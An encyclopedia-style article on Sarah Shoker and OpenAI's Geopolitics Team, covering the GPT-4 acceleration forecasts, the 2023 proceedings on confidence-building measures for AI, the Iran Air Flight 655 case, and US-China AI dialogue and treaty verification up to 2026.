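# Sarah Shoker and OpenAI's Geopolitics Team

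## The Geopolitics Team and its forecasts for GPT-4, 2021–2023

Sarah Shoker is a political scientist who led the Geopolitics Team at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The team was part of OpenAI's Policy Research team. It studied how advanced AI affects relations between states, and published little. In some of the team's earliest work on record, Shoker and three colleagues worked on forecasts of whether releasing OpenAI's GPT-4 language model would speed up a race to build AI. They did this before the model launched in March 2023.

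### From drone warfare to OpenAI

Before she worked on AI, Shoker studied how armies decide who counts as a civilian. Her doctoral thesis at McMaster University in Canada, *Military-Age Males in U.S Counterinsurgency and Drone Warfare* (2018), examined a category that the US military used to sort people in war zones. According to AOAV, a British charity that researches armed violence, "military-age males" were all boys and men over 16, and officials in effect counted those in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence cleared them after their deaths. Counts of civilian deaths therefore tended to leave out men killed near a target, whatever they had been doing there.

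Shoker later published a book on the subject, *Military-Age Males in Counterinsurgency and Drone Warfare*. She argued that the category "military-age males" helped weaken the protection of civilians under Barack Obama, and she found similar problems in how the Bush administration identified combatants. The last chapters cover AI and autonomous weapons, where an algorithm that discriminates between groups of people could mistake civilians for fighters in a similar way.

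Shoker joined OpenAI in September 2021 after a postdoctoral fellowship at the University of Waterloo, according to The Org's career profile, *Sarah Shoker Ph D*. In a February 2026 essay, *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, she wrote that she led the Geopolitics Team for about three years, moved to two other teams and left in June 2025. Colleagues also often asked her for feedback on the company's rules for military use. She gives no dates for her time as lead, but counting back from her departure puts the start at about mid-2022 or earlier, well before GPT-4 came out.

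### What OpenAI hired the team to study

Husanjot Chahal, a member of the team, gave the clearest description of its place in the company in an autumn 2023 conversation with Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister. In the transcript, which Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs published as *Interview with OpenAI Researcher Husan Chahal*, Chahal places the team under Policy Research, which studied OpenAI's effects on the world and recommended policies to the company and to outsiders. Miles Brundage headed Policy Research for a time, according to Fortune (2025). The team did not handle diplomacy. In another conversation the ministry published, James Hairston introduced himself as the head of international policy, who coordinated OpenAI's work with international institutions.

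No public list of the team's members exists. Chahal came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in February 2023, according to The Org's *Husan Chahal*. Alan Hickey, another researcher, worked on global competition and dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses, according to a short Lawfare biography, *Alan Hickey*.

OpenAI's job advertisements give more detail about the team's agenda. In *Policy Research Scientist, Geopolitics*, the company sought a specialist in emerging technology and international security, who would be free to publish and to work with outside scholars. It listed sample questions, including how other geopolitical actors might anticipate and react to OpenAI's developments, and which confidence-building measures (steps that make rivals more predictable to each other) would encourage trust. Another was what the monitoring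 of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most mental tasks, could borrow from the regimes that limit the spread of weapons.

In a later job advertisement, *Research Scientist, Geopolitics*, OpenAI claimed to have been the first AI lab to test whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It credited the team with that work, a publication on confidence-building measures, and research on how a model's release affects technological competition between countries. OpenAI made these claims to recruit staff, and the public evidence for the weapons testing and the research on competition is a few pages in GPT-4's documentation. By the time of the advertisement, the team's agenda had widened to AI in defence, tools for checking compliance with treaties, and science and global health.

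### Misperception and the security dilemma

The question of how other countries would react to OpenAI draws on the "security dilemma", which the political scientist John Herz named in 1950. It is a trap that states can fall into without any of them wanting a war. No authority above states guarantees their safety, so each protects itself. A government that arms purely for defence cannot prove this to its neighbours, because they cannot see its intentions and many weapons can also be used to attack. The neighbours arm in turn. The first government reads their response as hostility and arms further, and everyone ends up less secure at greater cost.

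Robert Jervis, who developed the idea in the 1970s, argued that the trap is worst when attacking is easier than defending and outsiders cannot tell which one a state is preparing for. General-purpose AI makes it hard to tell, because a government that watches a rival train a larger model learns very little about what the rival will do with it. Misperception can also do damage much faster if one side in a crisis mistakes an accident or an exercise for an attack. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop that the team co-hosted, lists inadvertent escalation and unintentional conflict among the dangers of foundation models, which are trained on very large amounts of data and can be adapted to many tasks.

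One standard remedy is arms control, in which states agree to limit weapons or their use. These agreements usually include verification, in which one party checks whether another is complying, for instance by satellite or on-site inspection. Another remedy is Track 2 dialogue, in which experts from rival countries who do not represent their governments can meet when those governments will not talk officially.

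One of Chahal's projects compared how governments in seven places that matter to the supply of semiconductors perceived the nature, degree and urgency of AI risks: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, India and the Netherlands. China was not included. Chahal started with national strategies and regulations, but found that countries discussed risk too unevenly for a fair comparison, so he also put the same questions to officials. Chahal told Tang that only British policy documents officially addressed long-term existential risk. Tang objected that Taiwan's ministry discussed extinction openly in transcripts on its website, which tends to support Chahal's worry about relying on strategy papers. Confidentiality terms with officials meant that the study might never be published, and there is no sign that it was.

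### The acceleration forecasts

GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a system card, a document on the model's risks and how the company tested for them. The card's "Acceleration" section has three paragraphs and four footnotes.

OpenAI worried that racing between developers would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring powerful AI sooner, a combination it called "acceleration risk". For background, a footnote refers to "Racing to the precipice", a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can skimp on safety to gain speed. Extra teams and extra enmity between them can raise the danger of a disaster. Less obviously, the danger also rises as the teams learn more about each other's capabilities. This result is awkward for the Geopolitics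 Team, which was about to recommend more openness between rivals.

To estimate the risk from GPT-4 in particular, OpenAI recruited forecasters. It chose them for their numerical track records in forecasting competitions, a standard it drew from Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting* (2015), and not for any knowledge of AI policy. They had to predict how changes to the launch would affect concrete indicators of acceleration risk. The changes concerned timing, publicity and the way OpenAI would sell access. OpenAI does not spell out the arithmetic, but for some indicator *I* such a forecast amounts to estimating

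E[*I* | launch six months later] − E[*I* | launch as planned],

where a higher *I* means a faster race and a negative difference means that waiting slows it down.

The forecasters expected several changes to reduce acceleration, of which OpenAI names two: delaying the release by a further six months, and publicizing it more quietly than GPT-3. OpenAI adds that it had learned from recent launches that a quiet release may achieve little when the new capabilities are easy for anyone to try. This is presumably a reference to ChatGPT, which had reached a huge audience within weeks of its release in November 2022. The forecasters also considered commercial terms, but the card gives no result for them.

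The technical report credits "acceleration forecasting" to Hickey, Daniel Kokotajlo, Cullen O'Keefe and Shoker, listed alphabetically. Hickey and Shoker were on the Geopolitics Team. Kokotajlo described himself as a member of Policy Research in an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*. O'Keefe held various policy and legal posts at the company, according to Lawfare's *Cullen O'Keefe*. The exercise therefore seems to have been a joint effort between the team and colleagues outside it. There is no record of who designed the questions.

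OpenAI also did not publish the number of forecasters, the indicators, the probabilities or the size of any effect, so a reader cannot tell how much a six-month delay would have slowed the race. It disclosed more about another set of forecasts in the same report, which predicted how well GPT-4 would write short computer programs by extrapolating from much smaller models. OpenAI registered those forecasts before training ended, plotted some of them against the outcome, and reported a miss on the easiest group of problems.

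The acceleration forecasts could not have been tested as cleanly, even if OpenAI had published every number, because nobody can observe what would have happened if GPT-4 had launched six months later. But OpenAI could have published what the forecasters expected under the plan it followed, and outsiders could have scored those forecasts. The company called the method experimental and said it was working on more reliable estimates.

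### Did the forecasts change the launch?

No public source shows that the forecasts affected the timing of GPT-4's launch. OpenAI wrote that acceleration risk was one reason it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before the launch, but it did not link those six months to the forecasts. The forecasters were judging a *further* six months' delay, and the GPT-4 system card gives neither the date of the exercise nor the launch date they had in mind. If they answered in the autumn of 2022, the mid-March release might already include some of that delay. If they answered in February 2023, OpenAI had their prediction and launched without the further delay.

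OpenAI explained its doubts about quiet publicity but gave no comparable reason for not delaying the launch longer. It said only in general terms that the launch balanced reducing risk against useful applications and the chance to learn from real use. A company can defend that trade-off, since some faults only appear once people use a model. But outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI balanced them well without knowing the size of the predicted effect.

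### Demand for competitors abroad

The card also reports a separate evaluation of GPT-4's effect on international stability. OpenAI found that the model's impact was most likely to come through greater demand for competing products in other countries. It listed structural factors that can speed up AI development: government innovation policies, informal alliances between states, existing export control agreements, and the transfer between scientists of tacit knowledge, which people learn by working together and seldom write down. OpenAI does not explain how export controls, which are meant to slow a rival, could speed up development. A plausible reading is that a country that cannot buy a technology has more reason to build its own. The credits have no separate line for this evaluation, but it matches the work on technological competition that OpenAI later counted among the team's successes.

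The prediction was right in direction, since competitors did follow. The Chinese company Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023, two days after GPT-4's release. In January 2025, the app from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States, so demand for foreign alternatives had reached OpenAI's home market too.

It was also an easy prediction to get right. OpenAI attached no date or quantity to it, and rivals would probably have appeared under almost any launch plan. Baidu announced Ernie Bot in February, before GPT-4 was public, which suggests that ChatGPT was the stronger influence. A government can also want an alternative for reasons other than winning a race. Taiwan was training its own open-source model, TAIDE, when Tang spoke with Chahal. Tang's reasons were that officials understand risk reports better once their own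 government has trained a model, and that Taiwan wanted to test ways of keeping its queries private. Both reasons would have applied even if GPT-4 had launched later or more quietly.

### Shoker's other work on GPT-4

The technical report lists Shoker in four more places. Three are shared credits, for contributing to training datasets, for adversarial testing within OpenAI, and for work on the system card and its analysis of broader impacts. Shoker is the only person listed in the fourth, for red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses) in non-proliferation, international humanitarian law and national security. That credit fits the system card's section on weapons, although OpenAI does not say who wrote the section.

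For that section, testers asked whether GPT-4 could help someone develop, acquire or disperse nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. They put a set of questions to both the model and ordinary search engines, and found that GPT-4 shortened the research, sometimes by several hours, without losing accuracy. The gain was largest for people without scientific training. The model was more often vague or wrong on multi-step technical instructions, and OpenAI concluded that access to it was not enough to build such a weapon, which would also require materials and equipment that are hard to get. The testers did not estimate how likely anyone was to try.

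OpenAI thanked Andrew Reddie, among other outsiders, for comments on drafts. Reddie founded and directs the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California, according to Tech Policy Press' *Andrew W. Reddie*. His lab partnered with the team on the 2023 workshop.

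## Confidence-building measures for AI, 2023

The Geopolitics Team's best-documented work is the workshop it held with Andrew Reddie's lab at Berkeley. OpenAI published the proceedings, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, on 1 August 2023. In them, Shoker, Reddie and 21 co-authors describe six groups of measures that companies or governments could take to keep foundation models from starting or worsening an international crisis.

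### The workshop

Seven of the 23 authors worked at Berkeley and five at OpenAI, including Chahal, Hickey and O'Keefe. The others came from Anthropic, Microsoft, the model-sharing company Hugging Face and four research institutes in the United States and Britain. People from government also attended, but no named author worked for a government or listed a Chinese affiliation. Some participants chose to stay anonymous, so they may have been a broader group than the named authors.

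Participants heard presentations, then split into small groups to design their own measures. The proceedings do not give the workshop's date or the number of participants, and they do not attribute any proposal to a named participant. Shoker and Reddie are listed first, in order of contribution, and the other authors follow alphabetically.

According to a note on authorship, the claims "do not represent the views of any author's organization". So although OpenAI hosted the event and published the results, it did not commit itself to any of the measures, and neither did Anthropic or Microsoft.

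### Why not a treaty?

Confidence-building measures (CBMs) entered diplomatic language in 1975, when 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act and agreed to notify each other of major military activities and, if they wished, to invite observers. Ioana Puscas of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) traces this history in a 2024 study also called *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*. The United States and the Soviet Union had already set up a direct line between their leaders in 1963, and in 1972 they agreed on rules for naval encounters.

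Shoker and her co-authors wanted CBMs to accompany treaties and saw practical advantages in them. A measure that needs only a few parties takes less time and money to negotiate, and a voluntary one can attract governments that would not risk their credibility on a treaty. Parties can also revise or drop a CBM easily, which matters because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. CBMs can also cover technology that is not a weapon. The UN talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons deal with what states have identified as weapons, so they don't cover a language model used to summarize intelligence reports or forge a president's speech, though it could affect the course of a conflict.

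Shoker and her co-authors also argued that CBMs can start small and grow into formal rules. The European measures grew this way. The Stockholm Document of 1986 made some of them verifiable, and the Vienna Document of 1990 covered on-site inspections. But a government can drop a voluntary measure in a crisis, when it would be useful.

The proposals depend on treating AI performance and safety as separate research pursuits. States dislike revealing what they can do, so the authors argued that rivals could share safety research without disclosing how to make models more capable. They pointed out that companies already gave away safety tests and tools for tracing AI-generated content.

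Safety work is not cleanly separate from work on capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers steer a model's training, makes models refuse more harmful requests, but it also helped turn OpenAI's language models into a product that millions of people wanted. Shoker and her co-authors describe the red teaming of foundation models as often a search for capabilities, so rivals who test a model together will learn what it can do. This can show them how far ahead its developer is, even if the developer withholds its training methods. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, such knowledge adds to the danger.

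The proceedings do not discuss that result. They generally treat accurate information as good for stability, though some participants worried about exceptions. For example, machine learning might improve sensors enough to find nuclear-armed submarines, which deter an attack only while they can hide.

### The six groups of measures

**Crisis hotlines** help states find out who, or what, made a decision. If an automated system fires on a ship, the other side needs to know quickly whether anyone ordered it. Participants proposed that competing states build on their existing military hotlines, which they could also use to explain in advance what they would regard as an attack.

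In February 2023, a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States, and China's armed forces then refused a hotline call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, which showed a weakness of hotlines. Some researchers said the Chinese military saw transparency as a disadvantage and thought confidence-building measures made brazen American behaviour seem normal. Another pointed to officers' fear of being blamed for a mistake or of bringing bad news to their superiors. A better procedure might help officers who fear blame, but it would do little to persuade a government that thinks the hotline works against it. The paper concluded that hotlines may first need a shared view of the risks, and that a third major power could exploit calls between the other two.

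**Incident sharing** would help states tell an accident from a deliberate act, and help developers avoid repeating each other's failures. Participants suggested a database of international security incidents caused by foundation models, perhaps focused on unusual vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour. Sharing could begin informally, with a meeting between companies, and later gain a coordinating body like the emergency response teams in cybersecurity. Public databases at the time mostly contained journalists' investigations. Participants could not settle what counts as an incident, why anyone would report one, or how to ensure accurate reports while protecting trade secrets and users' privacy.

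**System cards** like GPT-4's could keep rivals from misjudging what a system is for and where it fails. For military systems, the authors wanted the cards to include the risk that operators rely on the machine too much, so that observers could interpret strange behaviour after an accident. They cited the dispute over a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya, which a 2021 UN report described as an autonomous weapon used in combat. Outsiders can seldom check a card, because it often describes the base model while the public can use only a version with added safety training. A military rival may also have reasons to exaggerate or understate what its model can do. Many cards sat on code-sharing websites that policymakers rarely visit. The authors mentioned a less revealing alternative, in which a government publishes its testing procedures or just names the officials who must approve a worrying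 capability.

**Provenance records and watermarks** are measures against forged evidence. In March 2022 a fake video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, telling his soldiers to surrender. A forger could go further and release a series of fakes between real events to build a believable false history. A provenance record is attached to a file, secured cryptographically, and shows the file's origin and edits. A watermark is a statistical pattern hidden in a model's output, for instance by making a language model choose unlikely sequences of words. Paraphrasing can remove a watermark from text, JPEG compression can remove some from images, and a forger can add a false mark to a genuine file.

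Marking also faces commercial and political objections. Developers may fear that marks will put off customers, and small ones may lack the money to add them. States sometimes choose a technology because nobody can trace its use to them. As a fallback, the authors proposed that a government commit, alone if necessary, to marking the AI content in its own diplomacy. This could help others recognize its genuine messages but would not stop a forger.

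**Joint red teaming and table-top exercises** are meant to correct mistaken ideas about a rival's intentions and emergency procedures. In a table-top exercise, participants talk through their responses to an imagined crisis. The authors' model was Locked Shields, an annual cyber defence exercise run by a NATO centre. More than 2,000 experts from 32 countries attended in 2022. The authors suggested that UNIDIR could host a similar exercise for AI. But NATO members already trust one another, and the authors admitted that even a simulation can be hard to organize where trust is low.

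**Sharing datasets and evaluations** has the weakest connection to misunderstanding between states. Its main purpose is to stop models from helping people build weapons. Companies would share examples of dangerous requests that models should refuse, and common tests of whether models refuse them. Small developers could then use tests they could not afford to create. US export rules restrict some of the relevant science, so many companies test only with information the rules don't cover. Refusals also cover only known dangers, so they would miss a new compound that a model discovered.

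### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. "Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence" uses the case to show how people and machines can fail together. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis radar and missile system "incorrectly identified the commercial airliner as a military aircraft" and then corrected itself, but the crew continued to rely on the first identification.

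The US investigation that they cite does not support this account. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team analysed the ship's data tapes for the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Aegis had tracked the aircraft climbing steadily from take-off and had recorded only the correct civilian transponder signal for it, so there was no mistaken first reading to correct. Fogarty concluded that the system "functioned as designed", and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. In his endorsement of the report, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft.

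The airliner took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield it shared with Iranian fighters, while the Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian boats. The mistake began when an operator on the Vincennes selected the aircraft on his console and checked its transponder with a separate device. This device did not follow a moving target automatically, and he left it pointed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds. It picked up a military signal, probably from a plane on the ground, and he announced an F-14 fighter. Another officer called out that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and Captain William Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

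Shortly before Rogers fired, crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, although it was still climbing. Fogarty's medical advisers suspected that stress had led one of the crew to fit the data to the attack he expected. *The Fog of War*, Samuel Cox's 2018 US Navy history of the incident, gives another explanation. When Rogers asked about the contact, he used a track number that the computer had since reassigned to an American jet descending over the Gulf of Oman, so the answer he received correctly described that jet instead. If Cox is right, the equipment contributed more than the phrase "functioned as designed" suggests.

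Official accounts of the shootdown warrant some caution. Crowe first told the public that the airliner was diving and outside its air corridor, but Fogarty found both claims wrong, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. According to Cox, the public version of the investigation also left out that the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters. The Navy also had a reason to protect Aegis, which was expensive. But the finding about Aegis rests on recorded data, and evidence from a nearby frigate, USS Sides, matched it.

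What happened aboard the Sides also supports the authors' broader warning about trusting machines too much. Its captain, David Carlson, judged the aircraft harmless. He later wrote that his ship's radar had shown it climbing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*. Cox adds that Carlson kept his assessment to himself because he assumed the Vincennes had better information. The Vincennes' radar data supported his assessment, but its crew had misread the situation.

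### Which measures could have helped?

Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, so a call between governments would have come too late. A local channel was more promising. The Vincennes sent ten warnings on distress frequencies, by Cox's count, but none on air traffic control frequencies. Fogarty thought the pilot was busy with the climb and probably not listening to the distress channel.

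The case for incident sharing is the strongest. On 8 June, less than four weeks before Flight 655 was shot down, USS Halyburton challenged a British Airways flight that was landing at Dubai. The pilot turned as instructed and almost hit another airliner. Dubai's controllers protested, and the American embassy apologized. After the shootdown, Department of Defense investigators found that the Navy's radio warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for, and recommended adding the aircraft's transponder code. A serious review of the June incident might have exposed problems with the warnings in time.

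A readable account of Aegis's limits might have made Carlson less deferential. It would have helped the crew of the Vincennes less, because they already had much of the information they needed. Five days earlier, the Navy had sent its ships a schedule that listed the flight, but a sailor who checked the schedule in the dark control room didn't find the flight on it. The airliner was also broadcasting a correct civilian code, the closest equivalent here to a watermark. The crew discounted the code because Iranian military aircraft used civilian codes too, and a watermark that rivals can copy would have the same defect.

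Exercises might have helped the crew use what they had. The Vincennes missed two exercises because it deployed early, and Fogarty recommended drills in which some approaching aircraft behave like airliners. The Navy could run such drills on its own. After the report, Defence Secretary Frank Carlucci announced psychological testing for operators and changes to the Aegis displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

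Fogarty also proposed a traditional confidence-building measure, in which the United States would tell Iran that US ships would presume aircraft crossing the Gulf above 25,000 feet to be harmless. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, rejected the direct message because the international civil aviation body was already handling the matter. Flight 655 had clearance only to 14,000 feet, so the rule would have protected it only if Iran had changed the flight plan.

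### Obstacles and the view from governments

In their conclusion, Shoker and her co-authors name three obstacles. Policymakers know too little about the technology, and a diplomat cannot reassure another country about capabilities he does not know his own country has. There is also no obvious coordinator. An incident database, for example, needs money, staff and a third party that everyone trusts. Participants suggested new offices within existing government agencies, or new international institutions, including the much-discussed "IAEA for AI".

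The third obstacle is that countries have unequal reasons to join. Weaker states may suspect that the measures will lock in their disadvantage. Participants proposed rewarding members with access to testing facilities, and later with data and subsidies. But the authors doubted that shared data would attract the United States or China, the two countries whose rivalry worries them most, because both already have plenty. In a September 2023 summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Reddie, Shoker and Leah Walker acknowledged that all six groups of measures still lacked an implementation plan that set timelines and divided the work between companies and governments.

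Puscas's UNIDIR study focused on governments. It contains its own list of possible measures, which she put to a group of UN member states in a workshop and a survey. She found growing support for CBMs but no advanced multilateral discussion of what they would contain. States that disagreed about a treaty on autonomous weapons also disagreed about the purpose of CBMs. Pakistan and the Non-Aligned Movement, among others, insisted that CBMs must not replace binding rules. Russia discussed them without reference to a treaty, and Türkiye wanted to give them priority as part of a step-by-step approach. Britain argued that a treaty could not replace CBMs and that they would be needed to implement it.

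This disagreement complicates the workshop's case for CBMs, which the authors presented as an accompaniment to UN negotiations. A government that wants a ban can reasonably suspect that others will offer voluntary steps to avoid one. Puscas also stressed that the procedures can create trust only if the parties develop them together. A workshop of mostly American experts could list ideas, but it could not develop procedures jointly with China or Russia.

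### The measures in 2025 and 2026

Progress has been most visible among companies and in domestic law. Leading developers now routinely publish system cards. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. A California law passed that year requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, and both China and the European Union have adopted rules on labelling AI-generated content. These steps protect users and inform regulators, but they do much less to reassure a rival military.

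They also do not show that the workshop had any influence. OpenAI was publishing system cards before the workshop, an industry coalition was already developing provenance standards, and in 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre had proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems. The proceedings cite all of this work and an earlier paper by Puscas.

Formal rules have developed more slowly. Puscas notes that the chair of the Geneva expert group on autonomous weapons put CBMs on the timetable for sessions in 2023 and 2024. But the Geneva talks have run for more than ten years without producing a treaty, and the United States and Russia have long resisted a binding one. This supports the paper's point that treaties are hard to negotiate. Even a binding text on autonomous weapons might not cover the forged videos and faulty intelligence summaries that concerned the workshop's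 participants.

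## Dialogue with China and arms-control analogies, 2023–2026

In July 2023, a few weeks before the Geopolitics Team published its workshop proceedings, OpenAI staff met Chinese AI experts in Geneva. They met again in October, and the Financial Times revealed both meetings in January 2024.

### The Geneva meetings

Scientists and policy experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere attended, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's summary of the newspaper's report (*Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*). The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions (Firstpost, 2024). The participants discussed how to develop more advanced AI safely and shared a concern about misinformation.

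The Shaikh Group, which mediates in regions of conflict, convened the meetings. American, British and Chinese officials knew about them, according to the newsletter Ben's Bites. Google DeepMind did not attend but received a briefing. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part either, so nobody present could commit the companies that were training China's leading models. The meetings could at best produce ideas for the Chinese academics to take home.

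These were Track 2 talks, though not labeled as such, and the team's proceedings recommended such talks as a setting for crisis exercises between rivals. The work would have suited Shoker's team, but there is no public evidence that she or her colleagues attended the meetings or helped prepare them.

Unofficial contacts have since increased. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, cites a count of 12 Track 2 dialogues on AI between China and the West. In October 2026, a Beijing-based AI safety group visited OpenAI employees in San Francisco and raised the possibility of a coordinated international slowdown, according to Focal News' *Chinese AI Safety Delegation Briefs OpenAI Staff in San Francisco* (2026).

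### Official talks

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments would hold talks on AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called this a modest result and noted that the Chinese statement was vaguer than the American one. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans brought technical experts, while a foreign ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese side. Scott Singer, who convenes Track 2 dialogues between the two countries, wrote for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) that the meeting "failed to deliver meaningful progress". Biden and Xi made more progress on a narrower subject in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

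The talks resumed under Donald Trump. China announced a dialogue on AI after his summit with Xi in Beijing in May 2026, but the US government had made no similar announcement when CSIS, a Washington think tank, published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. In July, former American officials defended the talks as a way to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities, Vincent Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say little.

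In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Trump was less keen in public, posting that he wanted to leave "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI, "exactly where it is", and adding, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" Eva Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, described this gap between Trump's public statements and his officials' diplomacy. Two days after the post, both governments announced a channel for AI-related incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

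The channel combines two of the workshop's ideas from 2023, hotlines and incident sharing. Bessent gave the same reason for it as the workshop had. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports, and expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release. There is no evidence that either government took the idea from OpenAI or Berkeley, and hotlines are an obvious proposal. In mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

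Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent then said that they had agreed to keep humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he gave a narrower version, that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The broad version would cover a ship's automatic defences against missiles, while the narrow one might cover only the order to begin a campaign. The agreement is known from Bessent's account in a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He did not explain how either country would check the other's compliance.

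### OpenAI's position in September 2026

OpenAI's public statements about China varied during 2026. In May its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, supported a global AI governance body that the United States would lead and China would join, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). In July another executive warned of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology, according to Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026).

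By September the company was backing cooperation again. Maria Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways*, reported that OpenAI wanted national AI safety institutes to help set standards, working through a centre in the US Commerce Department. It also proposed shared measures for classifying incidents in testing and in real use. Three years earlier, workshop participants could not agree on what counts as an incident, and the new alert channel will need a definition.

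Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, called communication between the US and China a "starting place", according to J.D. Capelouto (2026), in *OpenAI exec is ‘cautiously optimistic’ about the US working with China*. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the UN Security Council for fast, shared incident reporting. He said OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. In a policy document from about this time, OpenAI promised to advocate compatible international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop".

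These proposals warrant caution on commercial grounds because, as Roytburg points out, a few well-funded companies could most easily meet the testing and verification requirements that OpenAI and Anthropic favour. China may also be reluctant to accept standards drawn up under American leadership. Shoker had left OpenAI 15 months earlier, and no public source connects the proposals to her former team.

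### How treaties check compliance

A government can warn a rival about an accident without letting inspectors in, but two governments that want to limit what each other builds need some form of verification. The 2023 proceedings name several existing treaties as precedents but do not describe how the treaties' checks work.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors audit these declarations by weighing and sampling the material, sealing containers and leaving cameras running between visits. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and tries to detect the loss of that much before anyone could make a weapon from it. Iraq exposed a weakness in this method by running a secret programme alongside its declared sites until 1991.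 Many countries have since accepted a protocol that gives inspectors wider access.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also has a permanent inspectorate. Its staff watched members destroy their declared stockpiles until the work ended in 2023, and still visit civilian plants that handle chemicals with military uses. A member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another country.

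The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 lets members photograph one another's territory from unarmed aircraft, using cameras of an agreed quality and with officials from the observed country on board. Other members can obtain copies of the pictures. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021, so an agreement with workable checks can still fail for political reasons.

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* also lists the Biological Weapons Convention among treaties with third-party verification. This is a mistake, because the convention has no inspectorate, and negotiations to add an inspection system collapsed in 2001. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the suspected state or an ally may have a veto. Biological weapons are arguably a closer precedent for AI models than nuclear weapons are, because both give inspectors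 little to weigh or photograph. A laboratory can grow a dangerous culture from a tiny sample, using equipment that also has peaceful uses, and anyone who obtains a model's files can copy them at almost no cost.

### Why chip controls may not prevent misuse

Because software spreads easily, governments have focused on controlling hardware. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and Russia. Shoker and her co-authors thought such controls were "likely to be insufficient for preventing misuse".

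Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with fewer or weaker chips. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further, can adapt it to a harmful purpose at a small fraction of the original cost. Users can also access powerful models over the internet without owning the chips, or download open models and run them wherever they like. The paper also raises a political objection, that denying a country new technology does not change how it uses the technology it already has.

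In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close one related gap by tightening restrictions on advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese customers can rent computing power. The other problems remain. But these arguments concern misuse, and a control that fails to stop a criminal from adapting a small model might still slow a government that wants to train a very large one.

### An "IAEA for AI"

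On 22 May 2023, Altman and fellow OpenAI leaders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published a post called "Governance of superintelligence". They wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for the most advanced AI projects. Above some threshold of capability or computing power, an international authority would inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. They thought tracking computing power and energy use could help.

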